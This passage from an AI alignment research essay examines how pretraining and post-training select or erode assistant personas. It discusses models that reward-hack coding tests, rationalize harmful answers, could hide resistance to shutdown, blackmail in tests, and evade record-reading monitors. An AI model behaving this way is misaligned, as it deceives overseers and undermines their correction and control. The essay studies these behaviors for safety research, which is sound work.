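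They attribute the difference to the response format or to the phrasing of AI-written text. Under the persona selection model, the format may matter because a story about a villain is evidence about the villain, while a harmful reply to a user is evidence about the Assistant. On that reading, training has to connect the trait to the Assistant's own replies, and a model can represent the trait well without that connection.

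### Changing the pretraining text

A stronger test changes what a model learns in pretraining, keeps post-training the same, and measures the finished assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI. For two others, they added AI-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

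The test questions offered a choice between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The added documents covered the scenarios in one set of questions but not those in the other. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
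|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a system prompt instructing it to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time in the covered scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good examples. The pretraining text therefore affected the assistant's behavior as well as what it could represent.

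Less predictably, the model trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. Marks and colleagues cite this study as evidence that descriptions of malign AIs make the finished assistant more malign, but that happened only when the documents came late in training. The simplest version of selection, in which more text about a character gives that character more weight in the assistant, doesn't explain this reversal.

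Good examples also worked when they were added late. Adding 500 million tokens of them in the last 1% of base-model training led to a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the researchers spread about ten times as many tokens throughout training. This suggests that a developer can wait until late in training and lose little of the benefit, whereas Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue for intervening in the earliest stages of pretraining, because persona vectors form then.

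The experiment has important limits. Choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting over a long task. The models were small, and each condition had one training run. Post-training did not include RLVR, and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people rather than the scenarios in the test.

It also changed how often certain characters appeared without removing a disposition entirely. The filtered text still contained human honesty and deceit. To tell whether a few training examples select an existing disposition or create a new one, researchers would need to remove every trace of the disposition from one model's pretraining text, then test whether the examples that produce it in an ordinary model also produce it in that one.

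Training on good examples did not protect the models from emergent misalignment, perhaps partly because a few harmful examples can cancel its effect. It reduced the misalignment rate from 45% to 9%, which lowered the odds of a misaligned choice from about 0.82 to 0.10, a factor of about eight, or 3 bits. If those odds behaved like the odds between two personas, and each harmful example supplied 2 bits of evidence, then by this rough calculation two examples would be enough to cancel the benefit of billions of training tokens.

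## Whether a cheaply acquired disposition survives further training

A disposition that takes little training to select may also take little further training to lose. This helps a developer who wants to remove a bad disposition, but it is a problem if the disposition is good and most of the training is still to come.

### Undoing emergent misalignment

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who found the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, also tried to reverse emergent misalignment. They took a copy of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned it on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, a grading model judged only 0.1% of its answers to 44 test prompts, a single ambiguous answer, to be malicious or in favor of illegal or unethical acts. The researchers report using 120 examples, although 35 steps of four examples is 140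 and their summary table gives 200. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, with 0.5% of answers still judged misaligned after 35 steps.

Repairing the model took roughly a fortieth as many examples as damaging it, but that doesn't mean good behavior is forty times as easy to teach. The 6,000 examples used to damage it may have been far more than necessary, and GPT-4o's original post-training had already strongly favored the ordinary Assistant.

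The repair was also incomplete. On a wider set of tests, every kind of bad behavior declined, but some were still above their original levels after 180 steps. The copy retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the copy retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from another field mainly suppresses the broad misalignment without reversing the original training. If so, a cue might still bring the misalignment back, as it did in Dubiński's models, which did well on standard questions but not when the prompt resembled the insecure-code data. The 44 prompts would probably not detect misalignment that depends on such a cue.

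*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested how durable such a repair is by training one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the repaired model again.

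Their abstract also attributes most of the rapid repair to answer length. The results they describe support this less clearly, since the model still became aligned again when answers were matched for length. Only its apparent immunity to a second round of bad data disappeared. Training on good or bad advice could reverse the effect of the other, as we would expect if both personas remained available and the latest training data determined which one the model adopted.

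### The elasticity account

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published at ACL 2025) gives a different reason to expect fragility. It argues that models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to pull them back toward the behavior they learned in pretraining.

Their argument treats a model as a compressor of its training text, since a model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits. A compressor with limited capacity does best overall by favoring the largest dataset. Ji and colleagues consider a model trained on a huge pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset, then add a little new data that differs from both. They derive that compression gets worse on both original datasets, in inverse proportion to their sizes:

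change on alignment data ∝ (pretraining size / alignment size) × change on pretraining data

If a model is trained on 10 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 1 billion tokens of alignment data, the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger. New data that barely affects how the model predicts ordinary text could then do great damage to its alignment. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the weaker spring, which represents the alignment data, stretches much further.

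A simpler calculation gives a similar ratio. Suppose training has minimized the total loss n₁L₁ + n₂L₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two datasets and L₁ and L₂ are the average losses on them. Near a minimum, a small change to the parameters hardly affects the total, so

n₁ΔL₁ + n₂ΔL₂ ≈ 0

If the loss on the alignment data rises by 1 bit per token, the loss on the pretraining text falls by about 0.0001 bits, so the model moves back toward its pretraining as it loses its alignment.

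Both versions assume that every token counts equally, as if developers had mixed the pretraining and alignment data together. In practice, alignment training comes last and doesn't revisit the pretraining text. If dataset size alone decided the outcome, the 1,000 examples in *LIMA* could hardly have turned a base model into an assistant. In the experiments with planted documents, the number of examples also mattered much more than their share of the data. Ji and colleagues identify a different weakness, an assumption about how probability is distributed across the texts in each dataset.

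### Tests of elasticity

Ji and colleagues did train models in sequence. In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Llama models on ordinary instructions, truthful answers or safe conversations, and saved copies at three points. They then trained an earlier copy on a later copy's answers, and the later copy on the earlier one's. Training the later copy on the earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. They conclude that returning toward the base model is easier than moving away from it. But the two directions used different text, so the earlier copies' answers may just have been easier to predict.

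The second experiment tested what they call rebound. They trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of a desired behavior, either positive film reviews or safe replies, and then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of its opposite. Models trained on more examples of the desired behavior started out better, then fell faster and ended up worse. The fall was steep at first and later leveled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text.

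Surprisingly, additional good training left models worse off. A steep fall that levels off is less informative, because ordinary learning produces the same pattern when the new examples demonstrate the opposite behavior. To isolate a tendency to return to pretrained behavior, researchers would need later training data that is neutral about the behavior.

Two later papers build on this work. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) models training as a driving force from the new data opposed by a rebound force inside the model. In its experiments, models returned quickly to their baseline however many steps of the original fine-tuning they had received, so longer training in the same direction did little to prevent this. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies elasticity to single examples and attributes most of the reversion to those whose answers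 differ sharply from what the aligned model would have predicted. This brings elasticity closer to the persona account, since those examples are also the most likely to count as evidence for a different character.

### Whether the Assistant is the whole system

Preserving the Assistant's character preserves the system's behavior only if that character controls the behavior. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether it does. At one end, the network is a masked shoggoth, a popular image of an alien creature wearing a friendly mask. It has its own goals and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves them. At the other end, the network is like an operating system running a simulation. It has no goals, and any pursuit of goals comes from the simulated characters.

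On the router view, which falls between these, post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which persona speaks. Marks and colleagues illustrate it with two personas, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it could learn a lying version of Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob's denial would be honest, but the system would still be deceiving the user. Further training could therefore change the system's behavior while a selected disposition survived in every persona.

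The evidence is mixed. Given text outside a conversation, post-trained Claude models usually continue it much as a base model would, with no sign of a hidden agenda. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a bare request for a poem about cats as part of a notebook file and completed the file's formatting. But Marks and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a harmless probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads," which led to the harmless task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it generally favored the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model was close to even.

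The Assistant doesn't write the user's message, so post-training must have changed more than the Assistant's lines. Supporters of the shoggoth view can read this as evidence that the network itself has preferences. But the preferences are the same ones the Assistant expresses, so it seems at least as plausible that the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters, as supporters of the operating-system view can argue.

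Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect personas to account for most of a model's agency. Post-training may teach little that is new, and reusing a character is an easy way for the network to fit the training data. They expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows, because reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behavior from scratch. For example, networks that started from random parameters learned to play superhuman chess and Go with no human character to imitate. The second reason might fail on tasks unlike anything a person does, such as running machinery in hundreds of factories at once. They had not noticed the persona model becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training expanded substantially, but this is an impression, and they consider it plausible that the persona model will become much less useful.

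### How training for agency could distort the Assistant

*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, accepts that post-training first gives a model a helpful, harmless and honest identity. In the scenario, long training on difficult tasks then gradually distorts this identity without replacing it with another persona. The result would still derive from the Assistant but might no longer resemble any character in the pretraining text.

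In *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo (2025) explains how further training could loosen what a model counts as honest. A written rule such as "Always be honest" leaves open whether a misleading but literally true statement is acceptable. If a looser reading helps the model finish tasks or please its graders, training will favor that reading. The model can keep endorsing honesty while its interpretation of the word permits more and more. In the scenario, useful subgoals, such as acquiring resources, could also become goals in their own right after enough reinforcement.

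Kokotajlo also expects some principles to survive further training. A model can refuse ever to threaten a user without doing worse on its tasks. Refusing to take part in unethical projects could lower its helpfulness score, so training puts more pressure on that principle.

This argument is about future systems, and its details are uncertain. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, the scenario's coauthor recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals it depicts. But researchers can test the general mechanism on today's models. If it holds, a model whose rewards conflict with a principle should tend to reinterpret the principle instead of abandoning it.

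### Traits before and after reinforcement learning

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, came close to testing this. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, to have a character with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses, and prefer America. This training used AI-written documents, example answers and reinforcement learning with an AI judge, so it was much more extensive than training on a few dozen examples. They then used further reinforcement learning to reward breaking the rules.

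In one experiment, models were rewarded for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. In the model without character training, the rate of harmful answers to new requests of this kind rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The models with character training reached 60% by then, and by 120 steps their rate was about the same as that of the model without it. Rewarding the character on some of the other prompts slowed the rise, but the rate still reached 65%.

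In 92% of the harmful answers from character-trained models, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon." The figure was 34% for the original model after the same training. The character-trained models had therefore not simply forgotten their rules. Kokotajlo's argument predicts this pattern, but the experiment rewarded harmful answers directly, which is a much cruder pressure than ordinary work.

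Outside the behavior that earned rewards, the character held up better. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in coding environments where cheating paid. The results of the two experiments differed by trait:

| Trait | Later reinforcement learning | Result in character-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on coding tests | Rewarded cheating on code | Learned to cheat |
| Not gaming simple written tasks | Rewarded cheating on code | Still gamed them about half as often as the original model |
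| Not lying under pressure | Rewarded harmful answers to math-style requests | Lying barely rose, though it did rise in the original model |
| Preference for certain cheeses | Either kind | Mostly survived |
| Preference for America | Either kind | Often eroded |

The last row shows that opposing rewards are not the only ones that do damage. The preference for America also weakened under reinforcement learning that did not oppose the character, even when the judge still rewarded the character. Honesty weakened in one of the character-trained models, which lied more after the cheating experiment and also after ordinary training on bug fixes.

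These tests used one modest-sized model, with a single training run for each version of the character. Khursheed and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether character training lasts. For instance, the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under later reinforcement learning for capabilities, while some effects of alignment documents disappeared. They suggest that character may have survived in some of those studies because the later rewards did not favor the opposite behavior.

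In OLMo-3, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that RLVR weakened the steering effect of persona vectors only slightly more than preference training already had. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained with verifiable rewards solve problems about equally well whichever persona the prompt assigns, but can become worse at staying in character. Rewarding correct answers may therefore weaken the influence of personas in general without favoring a bad one. Part of that evidence comes from comparing Gemma models with Llama models, which differ in more than their use of RLVR.

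Public evidence about much longer runs is limited. The experiment with harmful requests lasted 120 steps, and frontier developers train for far longer on far more varied tasks.

### When later data counts against a disposition

In principle, later training should not change a disposition when models with and without it would give the same rewarded answers, such as correct solutions to algebra problems. But training may weaken a disposition against cheating if a hidden flaw in a task lets models earn full marks by cheating, because a model that refuses to cheat will score lower.

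Tasks that reward dishonesty can matter even when they are rare. Suppose a long training run grades 10 million answers, and honesty lowers the reward for 1% of them, or 100,000 answers. If each of these independently supplied only a hundredth of a bit of information, they would total 1,000 bits, while 500 yes-or-no human verdicts could supply at most about 500. Repeated versions of the same flaw would supply much less, so the variety of the flawed tasks matters as well as their number.

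Reinforcement learning gives an established disposition some protection, because it can strengthen only behavior that the model tries. But this mostly just delays change. A model that cheats once in 10,000 answers and writes 1,000 answers per training step will cheat about once every ten steps, and GRPO reinforces a successful answer most strongly when few others in its group succeed.

A model may learn to cheat in coding environments and remain honest in conversation, which would explain why Khursheed's models still gamed fewer written tasks. This separation can limit the damage, but it also makes the problem easier to miss, since a test of honesty in conversation could fail to reveal the cheating. It can also keep character training from changing how the model behaves on code. When Khursheed and colleagues mixed questions about the character into the coding runs, including questions about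 gaming a metric, the models cheated on code just as much.

Fine-tuning on neutral data can still cause drift, because all of a model's behavior depends on shared parameters. *Objective Matters* (2026) measured narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism in models fine-tuned on harmless tasks. With small and medium amounts of training, the shifts were modest and mostly within the margin of error. When training included a penalty for drifting from the original model, the traits showed almost no shift with any amount of training.

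Tice and colleagues measured the same three traits and found that ordinary post-training removed most of the effect their pretraining documents had on them, but not the documents' effect on choices in high-stakes scenarios. A developer who checks only one of these measures could therefore be wrong about the other.

A penalty on drift from the reference copy can protect a disposition, but it resists every other change too, including those needed for the new skills that later training is meant to add. It also preserves the reference copy's undesirable behaviors.

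## What a small amount of human data could do in a training pipeline built by AI

Nearly all the experiments on selection and creation used models that had learned from text written mostly by people. Models in a pipeline built by AI would not, so any forecast of what a small amount of human data could do there extrapolates from those experiments. The effect of a few hundred or a few thousand human examples would depend mainly on how well the model represents the disposition people want and on whether the examples distinguish it from similar dispositions.

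### The examples single out the right disposition

Suppose a model can simulate an assistant that always reports its own mistakes, and another that reports them only when somebody might check. People write 200 examples in which the assistant finds an error that no user or test would catch, and reports it. The two assistants would act differently in each example, so a handful might be enough to select the honest one. The rest could cover different kinds of work and offset flawed examples.

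A human anchor should work best in this situation. OpenAI's repair of a misaligned GPT-4o with about 120 examples is a similar case, because the model still had the ordinary Assistant persona for training to select. The result might not last, though, if later training rewarded hiding mistakes.

### The examples fit a neighboring disposition equally well

Marks and colleagues describe a developer who wants an assistant to keep its system prompt secret. When a user asks for it, the assistant could claim not to know it or say that it can't reveal it. Both replies keep the secret, but only the first is a lie, and they predict that training on it would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. Graders who check only for secrecy would approve both replies, so their verdicts would provide no evidence for an honest character over a dishonest one.

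More verdicts of the same kind wouldn't help much. Suppose two dispositions lead to different behavior in one ordinary conversation out of 1,000. If people judge 1,000 conversations chosen at random, there is about a 37% chance that none of them distinguishes the two (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). Fifty cases written to separate them would help far more, but somebody has to think of the neighboring disposition before writing those cases.

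People can also explain why they want a model to behave a certain way. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) compared training documents based on a bare list of rules with documents that also gave the reasons for those rules. Qwen2.5-32B misused its safety policies to justify harmful actions at a rate of 20% after training on the bare rules, 2% when the documents gave reasons, and 12% when they instead gave more detailed rules of the same total length. A page of reasons might therefore help determine which disposition a model learns when the examples fit several.

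### The model barely represents the disposition

Comfort with being modified or shut down may be a disposition of this kind. Characters who want to go on existing are common in human writing, including many fictional AIs. Training on a few hundred conversations in which an assistant says it doesn't mind being shut down could therefore select a character that does mind and hides it. Marks and colleagues warn of a similar effect if developers train an assistant not to claim moral status, since the model might infer that the Assistant believes it has moral status and is lying.

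General examples of good character might even make the problem worse. Marks and colleagues expect that an assistant that prefers not to answer harmful requests would also prefer not to be retrained to answer them. If a model links good values to resisting modification, human examples of good values could strengthen both.

But a disposition that is rare in stories can still be built from ideas people have written about. Li and colleagues reduced blackmail and other harmful actions in Qwen models by training them on documents about a specification. The specification explains how fear of termination can undermine good judgment, and it draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. These ideas might fit on a few pages, but the models trained on 41 million tokens of AI-written documents about them. The tests measured harmful actions, not comfort with being replaced, so a model that objected to being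 replaced but considered blackmail wrong would have passed.

Verdicts alone would be a poor way to instill such a disposition, because they can only reward answers the model already gives.

### What a thousand verdicts can specify

A thousand yes-or-no verdicts carry at most 1,000 bits on average. Selecting one of a million equally likely dispositions takes far less, about 20 bits.

Real verdicts carry less than the maximum of one bit each. Morris and colleagues calculate the useful information in a set of rewards as the number of answers multiplied by the entropy of the reward. If people approve 95% of answers, each verdict carries about 0.29 bits, and 1,000 verdicts carry about 286 bits. If they approve half the answers but make random errors 10% of the time, 1,000 verdicts carry about 531 bits. Either total is enough to select among many dispositions the model represents, as long as the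 verdicts concern cases where those dispositions differ.

By contrast, the program that brought Olmo3 32B to 78.4% on grade-school math in the task-complexity experiments was 1.2 million bits long, more than a thousand times the size of 1,000 bits of human data. People would have to give at least 1.2 million verdicts to specify an arbitrary program of that length. If a missing disposition required that much information, no realistic set of human verdicts could supply it.

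However, 1.2 million bits is only an upper bound on what this adaptation needs, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues may have missed a shorter program. Some of those bits may store details that don't affect the score, since 4,358 bits were enough to reach 72.2%. The 1.2 million figure therefore doesn't prove that 1,000 bits would be too few, and nobody has measured a comparable figure for honesty.

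Written demonstrations carry far more information than verdicts. If a model's loss on human answers averages 1 bit per token, 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each contain 500,000 bits, though much of that is about wording unrelated to the disposition. A demonstration can also show an action the model would almost never take, and it can include reasons. So a person who rewrites a bad answer and explains the change contributes much more than one who only marks it wrong.

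### How AI-written data limits what people can select

If the successor forms its representations from AI-written data, that data determines which concepts human examples can select. Suppose that in this data, an answer counts as honest whenever each sentence is literally true, even if the whole answer is misleading. The successor may learn this concept of honesty, and most human examples of honest answers would fit it. People could add examples in which misleading answers are rejected. These would select a stricter concept of honesty if the successor already represented one, but otherwise people would have to teach it.

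The cream cheese experiment provides some evidence for this kind of dependence, although Baines and colleagues clearly reproduced the effect in only half of their comparisons. Tice and colleagues' pretraining experiment provides more evidence. A mild form of the problem may already exist, since Marks and colleagues note that information about earlier chatbots appears to influence current assistants' characters.

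Training on AI-generated data puts rare dispositions most at risk, because a character that appears in few documents is in the tail of the data distribution. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes model collapse as the decline in performance when developers train successive generations of models on more and more AI-generated data. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites earlier work in which such training cut off that tail and eliminated rare events.

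A simplified calculation shows how this could increase the evidence needed to select a character. Developers can sample text at a temperature below 1, which makes likely outputs more likely. At a temperature of 0.8, a character's odds fall from 1 to 1,000 to 1 to 1,000^(1/0.8), or about 1 to 5,600. The table compares two pipelines in which this happens in every generation. In the first, each model learns only from the previous model's text. In the second, 1% of each generation's text comes from people, whose writing includes the character at its original frequency. The figures in parentheses are the bits of evidence needed to bring the character to even odds.

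| Generation | No human text | 1% human text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 (10.0) | 1 in 1,000 (10.0) |
| 1 | 1 in 5,600 (12.5) | 1 in 5,400 (12.4) |
| 3 | 1 in 720,000 (19.5) | 1 in 81,000 (16.3) |
| 5 | 1 in 1.4 billion (30.4) | 1 in 94,000 (16.5) |

With 1% human text, the character becomes much rarer but still takes few bits to select. Without human text, the number of bits needed triples in five generations and keeps rising. A thousand good verdicts could still supply 30 bits, but a character that appears once in 1.4 billion documents may be missing from the next training set.

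Theorists disagree about how much human data is enough to prevent collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, argues from a simple statistical model that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* cites a proof that any fixed share keeps a model within a bounded distance of the true distribution. But Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, conclude that the required ratio of human to synthetic data is higher than earlier work implied. In their model, the distribution of outputs θ changes over time at the rate

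τ(θ) − θ + μ(θ₀ − θ) + ε

Here θ₀ is the human distribution, τ is the effect of temperature, μ is the number of human samples per synthetic one, and ε is training error. At a temperature of 1, τ(θ) equals θ and the first two terms cancel. Any positive μ then pulls the model toward the human distribution, but a constant error makes it settle ε/μ away. With one human sample per 100 synthetic ones, an error of 0.001 in an output's probability becomes a shift of 0.1. A small share of human data can therefore keep the model from drifting without limit but still leave it far from the human distribution.

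The theorem of Marchi and colleagues guarantees stability only when human samples far outnumber synthetic ones. For ten equally likely outputs at a temperature of 1, the guarantee requires more than 200 human samples per synthetic one. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since any positive ratio would work in that example if there were no training error. The theorem therefore doesn't show that small shares of human data fail. All of these results also assume a steady supply of ordinary human samples, which is different from a file of verdicts on hard cases.

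An AI system could also reduce the influence of human data by choosing which examples to use. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026) argues that a system that selects demonstrations for fine-tuning implicitly chooses among behaviors such as truthfulness and sycophancy. If an AI system filters human examples for quality, it might discard the ones that differ most from what it would have written, and those may be the most informative.

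AI-written tests may not reveal the problem. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) proves that if two systems leave identical records but only one has drifted from its goal, no monitor that reads only those records can judge both correctly. Adding monitors that read the same records doesn't help. The proof is simple, but it gives developers a reason to keep some human cases out of training and use them as a test. If a model passes 300 such cases without a failure, its failure rate on similar cases is probably below 1%.

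### Experiments with a small human share

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on mixing human and synthetic data. In eight datasets on checking claims and answering questions from a source text, Ashok and May gradually replaced human examples with ones written by GPT-3.5, keeping the total fixed. Replacing up to 90% usually only slightly reduced the performance of a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on the data, while replacing the last 10% reduced it much more. With 5,000 examples in total, including just 125 human ones reliably improved performance over purely synthetic data.

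On the WANLI dataset, adding 200 human examples helped about as much as adding 17,700 synthetic ones. On FEVER, it took only about 1,200 synthetic examples to match the human ones. The estimate for a third dataset was about 282,000, but Ashok and May warn against taking such extrapolated figures literally.

The 125 examples probably didn't teach the model much about checking facts. They may have shown it how people write claims and questions, since the synthetic examples stayed closer to the wording of the source text. Human data also helped when the training and test examples came from different datasets, so the benefit wasn't due to the quirks of one dataset. But people wrote all the test sets, so the model may still have benefited from learning general features of human writing.

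These experiments measured accuracy and overlap with reference answers rather than a model's values. Ashok and May cite an earlier finding that synthetic data is less useful for more subjective classification tasks, so human data might matter more for values than for facts, but their experiments don't test this.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used data closer to values, namely human preferences between chatbot answers. GPT-4o labeled which answer in each pair was better, and the researchers trained a reward model on these labels. They then looked for pairs where the reward model's scores contradicted the label or only weakly supported it, added human labels for some of these pairs, and repeated the process. On HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, agreement with human preferences rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6%, using only 6% of the human labels.

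They then trained language models on the resulting preferences. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each model's answers better than those of the model before this training. TL;DR is a dataset of summaries.

| Preference labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
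| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeted human labels helped more than the same number added at random. They also did better than a full set of human labels, perhaps because the method removed noisy ones. But an AI judge decided the winners, so its biases may have affected the comparison.

The human labels also needed extra weight. In a smaller test on HH-RLHF, five rounds without human labels ended at 75.7% agreement, and adding human labels without other changes raised this only to 75.8%. Agreement reached 87.7% when Xu and colleagues also repeated each human label four times and left out more of the doubtful AI labels. A small amount of human data mixed into a large AI-made dataset without extra weight might similarly have little effect.

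Xu and colleagues' method is less suited to finding a consistent bias in the AI labels. A reward model trained on such labels would learn the bias, so its scores would support the biased labels instead of flagging them. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample of the labels that the reward model's scores support most strongly, less than 0.1% of the data. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) studies the case where AI labels outnumber human ones and reflect somewhat different preferences. Adding more AI labels gives a more precise estimate of the AI's preferences, which may still differ from people's. But 400 human labels on randomly chosen pairs could be enough to estimate how often the AI disagrees with people, to within about 5 percentage points.

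Small shares of human data have also worked for images. *SAIL* (2026) reports that a method for training image generators outperformed earlier methods with 6% of the human preference data. Like most studies of small shares of human data, it measures output quality. It doesn't test whether a model stays honest when nobody is checking, or whether the model accepts correction.

### Early, late or in the reward

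People have the best chance of affecting what the model represents if they add human data early, in pretraining or midtraining. But 1,000 human-written pages contain about 500,000 tokens, or one part in 20 million of a 10-trillion-token dataset. The planted-document experiments suggest that a small share can be enough to teach a narrow link, but nobody has shown this for a broad value. People could instead have AI expand a few pages, as with the trading charter, but they would then rely on the AI's interpretation of those pages.

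Training a model on documents early can also reduce the number of human examples it needs later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, models first trained on specification documents needed about 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach a similar rate of harmful actions. The advantage shrank as the number of examples grew, and one model eventually did as well without the documents when its examples included written reasoning. OpenAI found that, on tests unlike its documents, further reinforcement learning affected alignment more than the documents did.

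If human examples are added after most other training, their effects are less likely to be overwritten, and people can write the examples to correct faults they have already found. But late examples can most easily select among dispositions the model still has. They should also cover the work the model will do, since Khursheed's models learned to cheat on code even when training also rewarded good answers to questions about their character.

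Human judgments can instead shape the reward throughout reinforcement learning, the stage most likely to put pressure on a disposition. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The improvements extended beyond the training domains and persisted under adversarial pressure. This result supports putting values in the reward but doesn't show that a small amount of human data is enough to define them.

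A reward model trained on 1,000 human verdicts can score millions of answers, but it can also repeat its mistakes across all of them. If it wrongly approves 1% of dishonest answers, and the model being trained writes a million dishonest answers, 10,000 will earn a reward. The model being trained could then learn what those 10,000 have in common. People could catch this by judging highly rewarded answers during training, so it may be better to collect the 1,000 verdicts in stages than all at once.
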